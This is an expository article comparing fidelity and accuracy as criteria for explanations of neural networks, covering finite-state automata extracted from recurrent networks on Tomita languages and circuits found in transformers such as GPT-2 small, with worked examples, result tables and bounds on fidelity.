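# Fidelity versus accuracy in automata extracted from recurrent networks and circuits found in transformers

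## Networks, extracted automata, circuits and the two questions asked of them

A neural network learns from examples, and nobody writes down the rule it follows. To find this rule, researchers build an *explanation*, which is a simpler account drawn from the trained network. It can be a small machine that reproduces the network's answers, a subset of the network's parts, or a hypothesis about what those parts compute. From about 1989 to 1996, several groups extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. Since about 2021, others have isolated circuits in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

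We can check the answers of an extracted automaton or a circuit against the network's answers or against the correct ones. If the network never errs, the two checks give the same result. Most trained networks do err, so an automaton or circuit can pass one check and fail the other.

### A small language and a machine for it

A formal *language* is a set of strings. The running example here is the set of all strings of 0s and 1s that do not contain "000". It includes 0110 and 10010 but not 1000 or 010001. It is the fourth of seven small languages that Tomita chose in 1982 for experiments in learning a grammar from examples, and researchers have used the seven as test cases for recurrent networks ever since. Watrous and Kuhn's *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* reports that 1,103 of the 2,047 strings of length 10 or less, counting the empty one, belong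 to the language.

A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) can decide membership. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state and some of which count as accepting. A table gives exactly one next state for every pair of current state and input symbol. The automaton reads the string from left to right, moves as the table dictates, and accepts the string if it stops in an accepting state. Four states are enough for "no 000":

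| State | What it keeps track of | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | The string so far is empty or ends in 1 | B | A | Yes |
| B | It ends in a single 0 | C | A | Yes |
| C | It ends in two 0s | D | A | Yes |
| D | 000 has occurred | D | D | No |

The automaton accepts 10010, passing through states A, B, C, A and B. It rejects 1000, passing through A, B, C and D, and no later symbol can move it out of D.

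A language is *regular* if some DFA accepts all of its strings and no others. A language is not regular if recognizing it requires unlimited memory. For example, the set of strings with as many 0s as 1s is not regular, because a fixed number of states cannot keep a count that can grow without limit.

### Recurrent networks and extracted automata

A *recurrent network* also carries a state along as it reads, but the state is a vector of real numbers. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the update as

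$$S^{t+1} = F(S^t, I^t; W)$$

where $S^t$ is the state vector at step $t$, $I^t$ is the current symbol in numerical form, and $W$ is the set of weights, the adjustable numbers that training fixes. The transition table of a DFA is a function of the same shape without the $W$. In the "second-order" networks of this period each weight multiplies a product of one state value and one input value, so that the update depends directly on pairs of state and symbol, much as a transition table does. A squashing function then keeps every state value between 0 and 1. After the last symbol the researchers read off a single output unit. Watrous and Kuhn, for instance, took a value above 0.9 as "accept" and one below 0.1 as "reject", and counted anything between as undecided.

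Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Giles and colleagues used half the squared difference between the desired output for a string and the actual one. The training procedure calculates how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

A network can reach a low loss on its training strings without learning the intended rule. Watrous and Kuhn trained one network on about two dozen strings of Tomita's third language until its mean squared error was below 10⁻⁸. It then classified only 78% of all strings up to length 10 correctly. They suggested that so few examples may not have uniquely determined the language.

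Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network with three hidden units (the units that hold its state) to predict the next letter in 60,000 strings from a small grammar. They tested it on 70,000 random strings, counting a string as accepted if the network had predicted every letter as a possible continuation, and it made no errors. When they grouped the hidden vectors by similarity, the groups matched the nodes of the grammar, which are the states of the corresponding automaton. Within each group, the vectors also varied with the path the string had taken to that node, which is information an ordinary automaton does not store.

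In the same study, a network with more hidden units than the task required could pass the same behavioural tests even though its hidden vectors no longer fell into groups that matched the nodes. A network can therefore give the same answers as an automaton without having internal states that correspond to the automaton's.

Giles and colleagues extracted an automaton from a network by dividing the range of each hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals, which cuts the space of state vectors into $q^N$ boxes for $N$ units. They treated each box the network visited as a state and recorded which box followed which on each symbol. A standard algorithm then merged redundant states to produce the *extracted automaton*. For the "no 000" language, once the network had learned the grammar, the number of states after merging settled at four for every value of $q$ they tested. Watrous and Kuhn placed their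 cuts according to where each unit's activations clustered, and moved the cuts when one box led to two different successors on the same symbol. They acknowledged that no set of cuts might work for some networks, which may then have no finite-state interpretation.

Extraction was already an active subject when *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992) brought it to the journal *Neural Computation*, and similar work continued into the mid-1990s. Surprisingly, this work found that the extracted automaton often classified new strings better than the network it came from.

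### Transformers and circuits

A *transformer* does not squeeze everything it has read into one state vector. It splits a text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector for each token position. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Two kinds of component read from it and add their output back to it:

- *Attention heads* move information between positions. A head gives each earlier position a weight and carries over information mainly from the positions with large weights.
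- *MLP layers* (multilayer perceptrons, which are small networks in their own right) transform the vector at each position separately.

Every component adds its output to the stream, so that output can reach any later component. The values a component produces on a particular input are its *activations*. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into *logits*, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over many positions.

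A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that someone claims carries out a given task. Much of this research relies on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers, and twelve MLP layers. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a program to search this model for circuits, treats the heads and layers as the nodes of a graph and the routes between them as its edges. Researchers choose what to count as a node, commonly heads and MLP layers, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that recent work has also used single neurons, or features that a second network picks out of the activations. A claim about a circuit therefore always depends on how the researcher divides the model into parts.

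Work on transformer circuits took shape with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the residual-stream picture that later studies adopted. The best-known example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", and across more than 100,000 such sentences the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple procedure for this task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that they believe carry out roughly these steps. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to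 the output.

Their explanation thus consists of a list of parts and an account of what each part does. The list could be right and the account wrong, which has no close counterpart when the explanation is just an automaton judged by its answers.

To remove the information a component carries, *ablation* replaces its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit research, lists these three options. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare the output with the intact model's.

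### Target, network and explanation

Both kinds of research involve the same three functions, for which Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, supplies a convenient notation:

- $h$ is the *target*, the correct input-output rule. For the running example, $h(x)$ is "accept" exactly when $x$ contains no 000.
- $f_N$ is the function that the trained *network* computes, mistakes included.
- $f_R$ is the function that the *explanation* computes. The R stands for the rules that researchers in Zhou's field extracted; here it covers automata and circuits as well.

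**Accuracy** is the share of test inputs on which the explanation gives the target's answer. **Fidelity** is the share on which it gives the network's answer, right or wrong. With $X$ as the set of test inputs,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \text{Prob}\{x \in X \mid f_R(x) \neq h(x)\}$$

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \text{Prob}\{x \in X \mid f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\}$$

Replacing $f_R$ with $f_N$ in the upper formula gives the network's accuracy. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines accuracy this way for both kinds of model, and defines fidelity as a relation between two models, without reference to the correct answers.

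A real network shows the difference. One of those that Watrous and Kuhn trained on the "no 000" language wrongly accepted 000 and 1000 and was undecided on 0100. It handled every other string up to length 15 correctly. Suppose that someone offers the correct four-state automaton as an explanation of this network:

| String | Target $h$ | Network $f_N$ | Explanation $f_R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0110 | accept | accept | accept |
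| 0100 | accept | undecided | accept |
| 000 | reject | accept | reject |
| 1000 | reject | accept | reject |
| 0001 | reject | reject | reject |

The automaton's accuracy is 100%. Its fidelity over the 2,047 strings up to length 10 is 2,044 out of 2,047, or 99.85%, if "undecided" counts as a disagreement. This equals the network's own accuracy because $f_R$ and $h$ are the same function, so agreeing with one means agreeing with the other. Fidelity also depends on $X$. For the same network and automaton, it rises to 99.995% over all 65,535 strings up to length 15 and is zero over the three problem strings alone.

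The terms "fidelity" and "accuracy" come from research on extracting rules from neural networks in general. In 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle published a framework that included both as criteria, along with consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou later argued that fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the network is wrong. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, applied that argument to modern explainable AI and replaced the count of disagreements in the formulas with an average loss. His version also covers numerical outputs, not only yes-or-no ones.

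A transformer outputs a long list of scores, and two runs may give the same top word with very different confidence. Circuit researchers therefore compare logits or whole probability distributions. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) use "fidelity" for the similarity between the ablated model's output and the full model's. The more common word in this literature is *faithfulness*, which can mean either the general claim that an explanation reflects what the network does or a particular score. Since the scores differ between studies, the term is not very informative unless the reader knows which measure was used.

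The target $h$ is also harder to define for a language model. Anyone can compute $h$ for any string when the rule is "no 000", but a language model's task usually has no such written rule. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a task exists for the researcher only as a dataset of inputs with their expected outputs. For inputs outside that dataset, $h$ may have no definite value.

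The two also differ in what $f_R$ is. An extracted automaton is a separate machine that runs without the network, whereas a circuit is part of the network, and its output depends partly on what the researchers put in place of everything they removed.

Even so, circuits raise a version of the puzzle that automata raised. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 79 heads keeps about 60% of the model's margin between answers, while an enlarged one of 189 heads does better than the intact model. The larger circuit's result is an improvement if the aim is to do the task, but an overshoot if the aim is to match the network. Is an explanation good because it matches the network or because it is right about the task, and what does either kind of success show about the mechanism inside?

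## Automata that generalised better than the networks they came from

By the early 1990s several groups could extract an automaton from a recurrent network, but it was unclear how good the extracted rules were. Omlin and Giles (1996) addressed this question in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, and wrote that to their knowledge nobody had discussed it before. They compared the error rates of networks and automata on the same test strings, and concluded that the best automaton extracted from a network "always outperformed" that network. Their tables support a slightly weaker claim, and give some idea of where the advantage came from.

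### Building an automaton from a network's states

Omlin and Giles used second-order networks and treated an output above 0.5 as "accept". Their algorithm is the box-cutting method that Giles had helped to develop a few years earlier, with $q$ intervals for each state unit. It explores the boxes in a fixed order:

1. Take the vector that the network holds before it reads anything. Its box becomes the start state of the automaton.
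2. From that vector, feed the network each symbol of the alphabet and note the box in which the new vector lands. If the box is new, it becomes a new state, and the vector that reached it first represents it from then on. If the box is already known, only record the transition.
3. Do the same for each new state in the order of discovery, so that shorter strings come before longer ones (a *breadth-first* search). Stop when every state has a transition for every symbol.
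4. Merge all states that no further input could tell apart. This is *minimisation*, and it yields the smallest automaton that accepts the same strings.

Eight units with ten intervals each give 100 million boxes, but the search only follows boxes that the network enters. In Omlin and Giles's example, with two state units and $q = 3$ on the "no 000" language, the search stops before reaching all nine boxes. Minimisation then gives an automaton that accepts exactly the strings without 000. This must be the four-state machine of the running example, since the minimal automaton for a language is unique.

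Step 2 matters most for what follows. Write $c(S)$ for the vector that represents the box containing $S$. The network and the automaton (before minimisation) then update their states as follows:

$$\text{network: } S^{t+1} = F(S^t, I^t) \qquad \text{automaton: } S^{t+1} = c\big(F(S^t, I^t)\big)$$

The extracted automaton is therefore the network with a rounding step after every symbol. Rounding can help or harm. If the vector chosen to represent a state moves to a different box from most of its neighbours, the automaton gets a wrong transition, which it repeats whenever it reads the same symbol in that state.

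### Choosing among several automata

Different values of $q$ can give different automata, even after minimisation. Omlin and Giles called an automaton *consistent* if it classified every training string correctly, and they often extracted several consistent automata from one network. They show three from a network trained on 1,000 strings, for $q = 3$, 6 and 8. The $q = 3$ automaton was the smallest and was identical to the target, while the other two misclassified some new strings.

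Their selection rule follows Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They start at $q = 2$, increase $q$ by one at a time, and keep the first consistent automaton. In all their experiments, this was also the one with the fewest states. The rule needs no separate test set, so every labelled string can be used to train the network.

### The experiment of 1996

The target was a randomly generated automaton with ten states over the symbols 0 and 1. Omlin and Giles listed 1,000 example strings, starting with the shortest and alternating between strings the automaton accepts and strings it rejects. Their training sets were the first 50, 100, 300, 700 and 1,000 strings. For each set they trained 25 networks with eight state units, gradually adding longer strings until the network classified the whole set correctly. They then extracted automata for every $q$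 from 2 to 10 and discarded the inconsistent ones.

The table gives average error rates, meaning the share of test strings that were misclassified. The short test set contained all strings of length 1 to 15 (about 65,000), and the long one contained 1,000 random strings of length 1,000.

| Training strings | Network, short | Smallest consistent automaton, short | Other consistent automata, short | Network, long | Smallest consistent automaton, long | Other consistent automata, long |
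|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 1.63% | 0.10% | 0.52% | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 4.93% | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 38.63% | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 38.54% | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With 1,000 training strings, the networks had an error rate of 4.59% on long strings and the automata 0.02%. Over 25 networks and 1,000 strings, that is about 1,150 mistakes compared with about five. With 300 training strings, the automata still made fewer than half as many mistakes as the networks, but their error rate was 12.39%, so some of them were not the right automaton.

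The word "always" is too strong. With 100 training strings, the smallest consistent automata did marginally worse than the networks on short strings, with an average error of 38.19% against 38.09%. The 90% confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so this is a tie. Omlin and Giles also tested strings of length 100, and the automata had the lower average error in the other fourteen of the fifteen comparisons. But these are averages over 25 networks, so they cannot establish that every automaton beat its own network.

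The claim that the smallest consistent automata "always" did better also covered the comparison with the other extracted automata, and it fails there too. With 50 training strings, the larger consistent automata had lower average error than the smallest ones on all three test sets. Omlin and Giles reported this result and noted that the intervals overlap, but their conclusion omits the exception. With so few examples, the networks and the automata all did poorly. On short strings, the smallest automata beat the networks by 18 percentage points but still got about two in five wrong.

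### Why small errors grow, and how rounding stops them

Omlin and Giles attributed the networks' poor results on longer strings to instability in their internal states. A network's vector for a state such as "the string so far ends in a single 0" differs slightly each time. Each update carries over the error from the last, and after enough symbols the vector may move into the region of another state. Training does little to prevent this, because a thousand of the shortest strings over two symbols run to only about ten symbols each, which is too short for a slow drift to cause a mistake.

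In a companion paper, Omlin and Giles, in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out the mathematics for networks whose weights they set by hand. Each state of the automaton has its own unit, which should stay near 1 while the automaton is in that state and near 0 otherwise. All the programmed weights have the same strength $H$. If the automaton remains in one state and other units contribute nothing, the value $x$ of that state's unit changes at each step to

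$$h(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-H(x - 1/2)}}$$

For $H$ up to 4, repeating this step brings any starting value to 0.5, halfway between "on" and "off". Above 4 there are two stable values, one high and one low. With $H = 3.8$, a unit that starts at 1 goes to 0.87, 0.80, 0.76, 0.73 and 0.70, and continues towards 0.5, where a small contribution from another unit can push it to the wrong side of 0.5. With $H = 7$, it settles at 0.96. Omlin and Giles programmed a random 100-state automaton into such a network and tested it on 1,000 strings of length 1,000. The network made no errors once $H$ exceeded 6.3.

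By the same formula, the drifting unit with $H = 3.8$ moves from 1 to 0.87 in its first step. If its range is split in two at 0.5, both values fall in the upper interval, so the automaton records a loop from that state to itself. It then stays in that state for any number of steps, while the network's value keeps drifting down. A finer grid reproduces more of the drift. With ten intervals, the automaton follows the unit down to 0.87 before it loops, and with twenty, down to 0.73.

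This may be why the larger automata in the experiment did badly on long strings. They too have exact states and cannot drift, yet with 1,000 training strings their average error at length 1,000 was 4.41%, almost the same as the networks' 4.59%. At length 100, their error was 2.00%, against 4.61% for the networks. So rounding itself does not explain the result on the longest strings, where almost all of the gain came with choosing the smallest automaton.

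A small automaton may do better because it is a simpler rule. Omlin and Giles held this view, suspecting that large automata overfit the training set. Alternatively, it may do better because it came from the coarsest grid, which removes the most drift. In these experiments the smallest consistent automaton always had the lowest $q$, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Minimisation makes the sizes comparable, but it cannot be the cause because it never changes which strings an automaton accepts.

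There is some independent evidence that rounding helps. Omlin and Giles mention that Zeng and colleagues, and separately Das and Mozer, built discrete states into the network during training and reported better generalisation without extracting anything first.

The networks did no worse on strings of length 1,000 than on strings of length 100 (error rates of 4.59% and 4.61% with the largest training set). If errors only accumulated, the networks should have done much worse on the longer strings. Possibly a network that enters the wrong state often returns to the right one a few symbols later, because different states of an automaton can lead to the same successor. The error rate would then rise at first and level off.

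### What the selection rule selects for

Omlin and Giles used the correct labels to filter their automata. This favours correctness over resemblance to the network, though less directly than it seems, because they trained the network until it classified every training string correctly. On those strings, an automaton that matched the labels also matched the network.

Omlin and Giles chose the smallest extracted automaton that fit the correct labels in the training set, and ignored the network's answers on other strings. This is a sensible way to find the target rule. To find the automaton most like the network, they could instead have had the network classify any number of new strings and counted how often each automaton agreed with it. They judged the result only by its accuracy and did not report its fidelity. Their error rates only give bounds on it.

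Preferring small automata was also bound to help in this experiment, because the target was an automaton with only ten states. If no small automaton could represent the target, the same preference could discard something the network had learned correctly.

### Correct automata from imperfect networks

Two decades later, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, again including Giles, repeated the comparison on Tomita's seven languages in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018). They trained second-order networks on strings of length 3 to 15. They replaced the fixed grid with *k-means*, which sorts vectors into $K$ clusters around $K$ centres. When vectors in one cluster led to different clusters on the same symbol, they kept only the most frequent transition, instead of letting the first vector to arrive represent the whole box.

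They then tested networks and automata on 100,000 random strings of length 200. They label the values in their results table "classification errors" in the caption but discuss them as accuracies in the text. Only accuracies make sense, because if the values were errors, the automata would have gone from partly right to wrong on every string as training improved. The table below shows some of these accuracies for two languages. The third Tomita language requires every odd-length run of 1s to be followed by an even-length run of 0s, and the fifth requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s.

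| Language | Training epochs | Network, short strings | Network, length 200 | Automaton, length 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3 | 10 | 99% | 9.1% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 30 | 99% | 51% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 70 | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Tomita 5 | 600 | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| Tomita 5 | 650 | 29% | 30% | 67% |
| Tomita 5 | 750 | 44% | 45% | 67% |
| Tomita 5 | 800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

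An *epoch* is one pass through the training set, and each row describes a separate network. On the third language, a network trained for ten epochs misclassified nine in ten long strings, yet the automaton extracted from it was correct. The network's states evidently formed the right clusters long before its updates were precise enough to keep them there for 200 steps. More training did not reliably fix the errors on long strings. The network trained for 70 epochs made no errors on short strings but still got 14% of the long ones wrong.

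On the fifth language, extraction gave a correct automaton only once the network made no mistakes. Changing a single symbol always moves a string into or out of this language, or leaves it out for a different reason, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such small differences make the language hard to learn. They argue that up to 750 epochs, training was stuck and the states had not begun to separate correctly. Rounding can recover the right states from a blurred version of them only if the network has formed that version. The incorrect automata still scored higher than the networks they came from.

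An extracted automaton can also generalise worse than its network. For the seventh language (a block of 0s, a block of 1s, and then the same again, where any block may be empty), the networks trained for 20 and 40 epochs classified 64% and 94% of the test strings correctly, while the automata extracted from them classified 0.2% correctly.

Long test strings pose a further problem because members of the language can be very rare among them. In the running example, 21% of strings of length 20 avoid 000, but only about six in a hundred million strings of length 200 do. Wang and colleagues sampled members and non-members in their natural proportions, so practically every long test string for "no 000" was one to reject, and a machine that rejected every string would score 100%. The automata extracted from networks trained for 40 or more epochs also scored 100%. Their networks scored under 1%,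 which means that they accepted nearly everything, although they had scored at least 98% on short strings.

The same imbalance affects their most surprising result. They trained two small networks, with nine state units each, to 100% accuracy on short strings of the third and fourth languages, and extracted automata that were wrong. These automata scored 93% and 98% on the short strings, worse than the networks. As the strings grew from 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more mistakes and the automata made fewer, until the automata were more accurate. Wang and colleagues explain that the share of strings that should be rejected rises with length, and that the wrong automata reject most of the same strings as the right ones. The automata therefore scored higher on longer strings because the test was easier, even though they were no closer to the target.

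Extraction sometimes failed on well-trained networks too. Wang and colleagues ran 130 extractions per language, using ten networks and thirteen values of $K$. The extracted automaton was fully accurate every time for the first language but only half the time for the third, and 75% of the time on average. Small values of $K$ caused many of the failures because they forced different states into one cluster. Some automata also had more states than the target, five instead of four for "no 000". Wang and colleagues attribute the extra states to their training data, which contained no strings shorter than three symbols.

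### Networks stopped early, and languages without an automaton

Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) deliberately left one group of networks imperfect in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, a study of 3,600 networks. They stopped training that group when its accuracy on a validation set (labelled strings kept out of training) passed 85%. They then used clustering to extract five automata from each network and kept the one that did best on the validation set, so the choice again depended on correct labels.

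The clustering methods gave automata with fewer than ten states for most networks. Dave and colleagues compared them with the query method of *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), which has the network classify whole strings and builds an automaton from the results. The query method produced automata with more than 100 states from networks partly trained on Tomita's fifth language, which needs only four. Dave and colleagues count these large automata as a sign of instability. But an automaton may need that many states to reproduce a network's irregular mistakes, in which case the clustering methods' automata are small partly because they leave those mistakes out.

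Their other test languages consisted of correctly nested brackets of several types. These languages are not regular, since the nesting can go arbitrarily deep. LSTMs and GRUs, two common types of recurrent network, came close to 100% accuracy on them. Yet the automata extracted by the query method were often worse than guessing, and the accuracy of those extracted by clustering varied widely from one training run to the next. The automata lost much of what the networks had learned, the reverse of the 1996 result. An automaton seems to outperform its network only when a small automaton can express the target language.

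### Networks that make no mistakes

An automaton cannot be more accurate than a network on test strings that the network always gets right. Michaud, Liao and colleagues worked with such networks in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). Their system, MIPS, turns a recurrent network into a short Python program. They collected 62 tasks on lists of bits or integers, such as adding two binary numbers or summing the last five entries, and left out any task on which no network reached 100% accuracy.

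For each task, MIPS searches for the smallest network that solves it. It then simplifies the weights in ways that leave the answers almost unchanged, rounds the state vectors to bits or whole numbers, and looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce the resulting transition table. In the network for binary addition, 10,000 state vectors fell into four tight clusters, which correspond to the possible values of two bits, the output digit and the carry. The extracted program updates these bits by ordinary column addition.

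MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of the 62 tasks. Rounding failed in some of the other networks because noise put a few wrong integers into the transition table. No formula then fitted the whole table, although a person could still see the intended rule. In others, such as one that finds the more frequent of two digits, rounding failed because the network kept a continuous quantity in its state, so there were no clusters to find.

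The addition program does have one advantage over its network. Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that it correctly adds any two binary numbers of any length, whereas tests on a network can cover only the inputs tried.

Some networks generalise to any length without help. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) proposes extracting an automaton by starting from a tree with one state for every possible beginning of a string, then merging states whose vectors are similar. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), van Rossem and Saxe found that training can do this merging by itself. Their network had 100 hidden units and learned from all sequences of up to ten symbols to tell whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. At every epoch they extracted an automaton without a grid, treating two sequences as the same state only if the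 network gave them the same vector.

At first the automaton grew into a full tree that fitted the training data. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and soon a finite automaton remained. From then on the network was right on sequences of every length tested, up to 10,000. According to the analysis, gradient descent pulls two nearby vectors together if both should lead to the same outputs, provided that there is enough data and the initial weights are small. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every later output. Since the merged vectors coincide, rounding has no drift to remove, and the automaton has no advantage over the network.

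### Extraction for accuracy's sake

Recent work has moved beyond strings of 0s and 1s. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles very large and even infinite alphabets. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, apply Omlin and Giles's approach to human languages. A *transducer* is an automaton that also writes output as it reads, for instance the third-person form of a verb. Ginn and colleagues say they care more about accurate transducers than about understanding the network. They change the network to suit the extraction by adding a training penalty that keeps its updates from magnifying small differences between states.

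Their results help answer a question the 1996 experiment left open, which is whether the network is needed at all if a small automaton that fits the labels does so well. OSTIA, an older algorithm, builds a transducer directly from labelled examples by merging states wherever this is consistent with the data. Its transducers fit the training data perfectly. On new words in Akan, a language of Ghana, OSTIA reached 53% accuracy and the extracted transducer 98%. In Tajik the figures were 0% and 94%, and the extracted transducer did as well as one that experts had written by hand. Swahili was the only language in the inflection results where OSTIA did better, at 57% against 53%. Small size and agreement with the labels are therefore not enough for high accuracy on new words, and the extracted transducers owe much of theirs to the way the network arranged its states.

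However, the transducers are not based entirely on the network's behaviour. When Ginn and colleagues recorded transitions for the training words, they used the correct outputs from the data instead of the network's predictions, so the network's wrong predictions for those words did not enter the transducer.

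## Why fidelity and accuracy conflict when the network makes mistakes

Omlin and Giles relied on correct labels, as did Ginn and colleagues. This improved accuracy but left out some of what their networks did. Zhou argued in 2004 that one must choose between fidelity and accuracy once the network makes a mistake, and called this the *fidelity-accuracy dilemma*. Suppose the network gets a test input $t$ wrong, so that $f_N(t) \neq h(t)$. An explanation that gives the network's answer copies the error and loses accuracy, while one that gives the target's answer loses fidelity.

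For example, the network that wrongly accepts 000 and 1000 differs from the four-state automaton for "no 000", which rejects both strings. To match the network, the automaton would need extra states that single out these two strings, which would make it larger and less accurate.

Zhou and his colleagues had published an algorithm that extracted rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and with moderate fidelity and high accuracy in another. They had not settled which configuration to prefer. Zhou also cited six studies in which extracted rules generalised better than their networks, and noted that raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would lower their accuracy to the network's. The algorithm in *NN2Rules* (2022) turns a network into a complete list of rules that always agrees with it, so the list has exactly the network's accuracy on test data.

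Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on inputs that the network gets wrong. On all others, matching the network means being right, so a poor explanation can often improve on both measures at once. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) reports both outcomes for neural copies of black-box models. At one setting of its method, the average classification error of three kinds of copy fell by 7% to 17%, while their average fidelity error rose by 4% to 8%. At the best settings, both errors fell.

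### Four criteria and two purposes

Zhou's target was the framework of Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, which had become the usual standard for judging extracted rules. Two of its four criteria are fidelity and accuracy. The other two are:

- *Consistency* means that rules extracted in different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way. (Omlin and Giles used "consistent" differently, for an automaton that fits the training set.)
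- *Comprehensibility* is how easily a person can understand the rules. Researchers usually count the rules and the conditions in each. For an automaton, the natural counterpart is the number of states.

*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a review of the field, also lists completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover.

Zhou thought the framework mixed up two purposes. One is to obtain an accurate system that people can read, which he called rule extraction *using* neural networks. The network is only a tool for this purpose, and anyone who found a more accurate learning method would use that instead. Agreement with the network therefore doesn't matter, so Zhou dropped fidelity from the list. The other purpose is to understand how a trained network works, which he called rule extraction *for* neural networks. For this purpose, he dropped accuracy. He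 even considered it undesirable for the rules to be more accurate than the network, because such rules cannot show how it works.

By this standard, the 1996 experiment was extraction using networks, so Omlin and Giles did not need to report fidelity. In *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Jacobsson (2006) described a different aim for extracted machines, which was to mimic the network while being easier to understand.

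An audit shows why fidelity matters. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone* (2026), researchers planted flaws in models that predict outcomes such as death. A language model then investigated each model by requesting predictions and built a simpler stand-in for it. The researchers scored the stand-ins against the audited models, flaws included. A stand-in that repaired a planted flaw would have been more accurate, but it would have hidden the flaw the audit was meant to find. On average, the language model's stand-ins differed from the audited models by 0.126 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of the outcome), compared with 0.186 for an analyst's stand-ins.

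Zhou's two lists still allow fidelity and consistency to conflict. If two training sessions produce networks that disagree on 5% of inputs, rules with perfect fidelity to each network must also disagree on 5% of inputs, so they cannot be fully consistent. Zhou keeps both criteria for understanding a network, but for that purpose inconsistency may be the correct finding.

Another purpose falls between those two. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, wrote that people use learning methods for performance and for discovery, often both at once. By discovery he meant insight into the data, such as which features mark a gene. Someone with this aim wants to understand the target rather than the network, so accuracy still matters.

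### What two accuracies imply about fidelity

Many studies report the accuracy of the network and of the explanation but not the fidelity. For yes/no tasks, the two accuracies at least set limits on it. Let $a$ be the network's accuracy, $b$ the explanation's, and $p$ the share of inputs that both get right. At least one of them is right on a share $a + b - p$, so both are wrong on the remaining $1 - a - b + p$. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers are the same answer. The two therefore agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

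$$\text{fidelity} = p + (1 - a - b + p) = 1 - a - b + 2p$$

The overlap $p$ cannot be larger than the smaller of $a$ and $b$. It also cannot be smaller than zero or than $a + b - 1$. Substituting these extremes gives

$$|a + b - 1| \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

An automaton that makes fewer errors than its network cannot be fully faithful to it. If the network makes 50 errors and the automaton makes 10 on the same set of strings, the automaton must be right on at least 40 strings that the network gets wrong, so they disagree on at least those 40.

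If the explanation is perfectly accurate, $b = 1$ and both limits equal $a$. The correct automaton for Tomita's third language came from a network with 9.1% accuracy on long strings, so the automaton's fidelity on those strings was also 9.1%.

Omlin and Giles's average accuracies on strings of length 1,000, for the networks and the smallest consistent automata, give these limits:

| Training strings | Network accuracy | Automaton accuracy | Lowest possible fidelity | Highest possible fidelity |
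|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.41% | 99.98% | 95.39% | 95.43% |
| 700 | 92.32% | 99.08% | 91.40% | 93.24% |
| 300 | 74.11% | 87.61% | 61.72% | 86.50% |
| 100 | 52.53% | 62.62% | 15.15% | 89.91% |
| 50 | 39.76% | 58.30% | 1.94% | 81.46% |

The limits are approximate because Omlin and Giles discarded the inconsistent automata. These limits would hold exactly for the average fidelity if every network had contributed one automaton, but a network that yielded no consistent automaton would count towards the networks' average and not the automata's.

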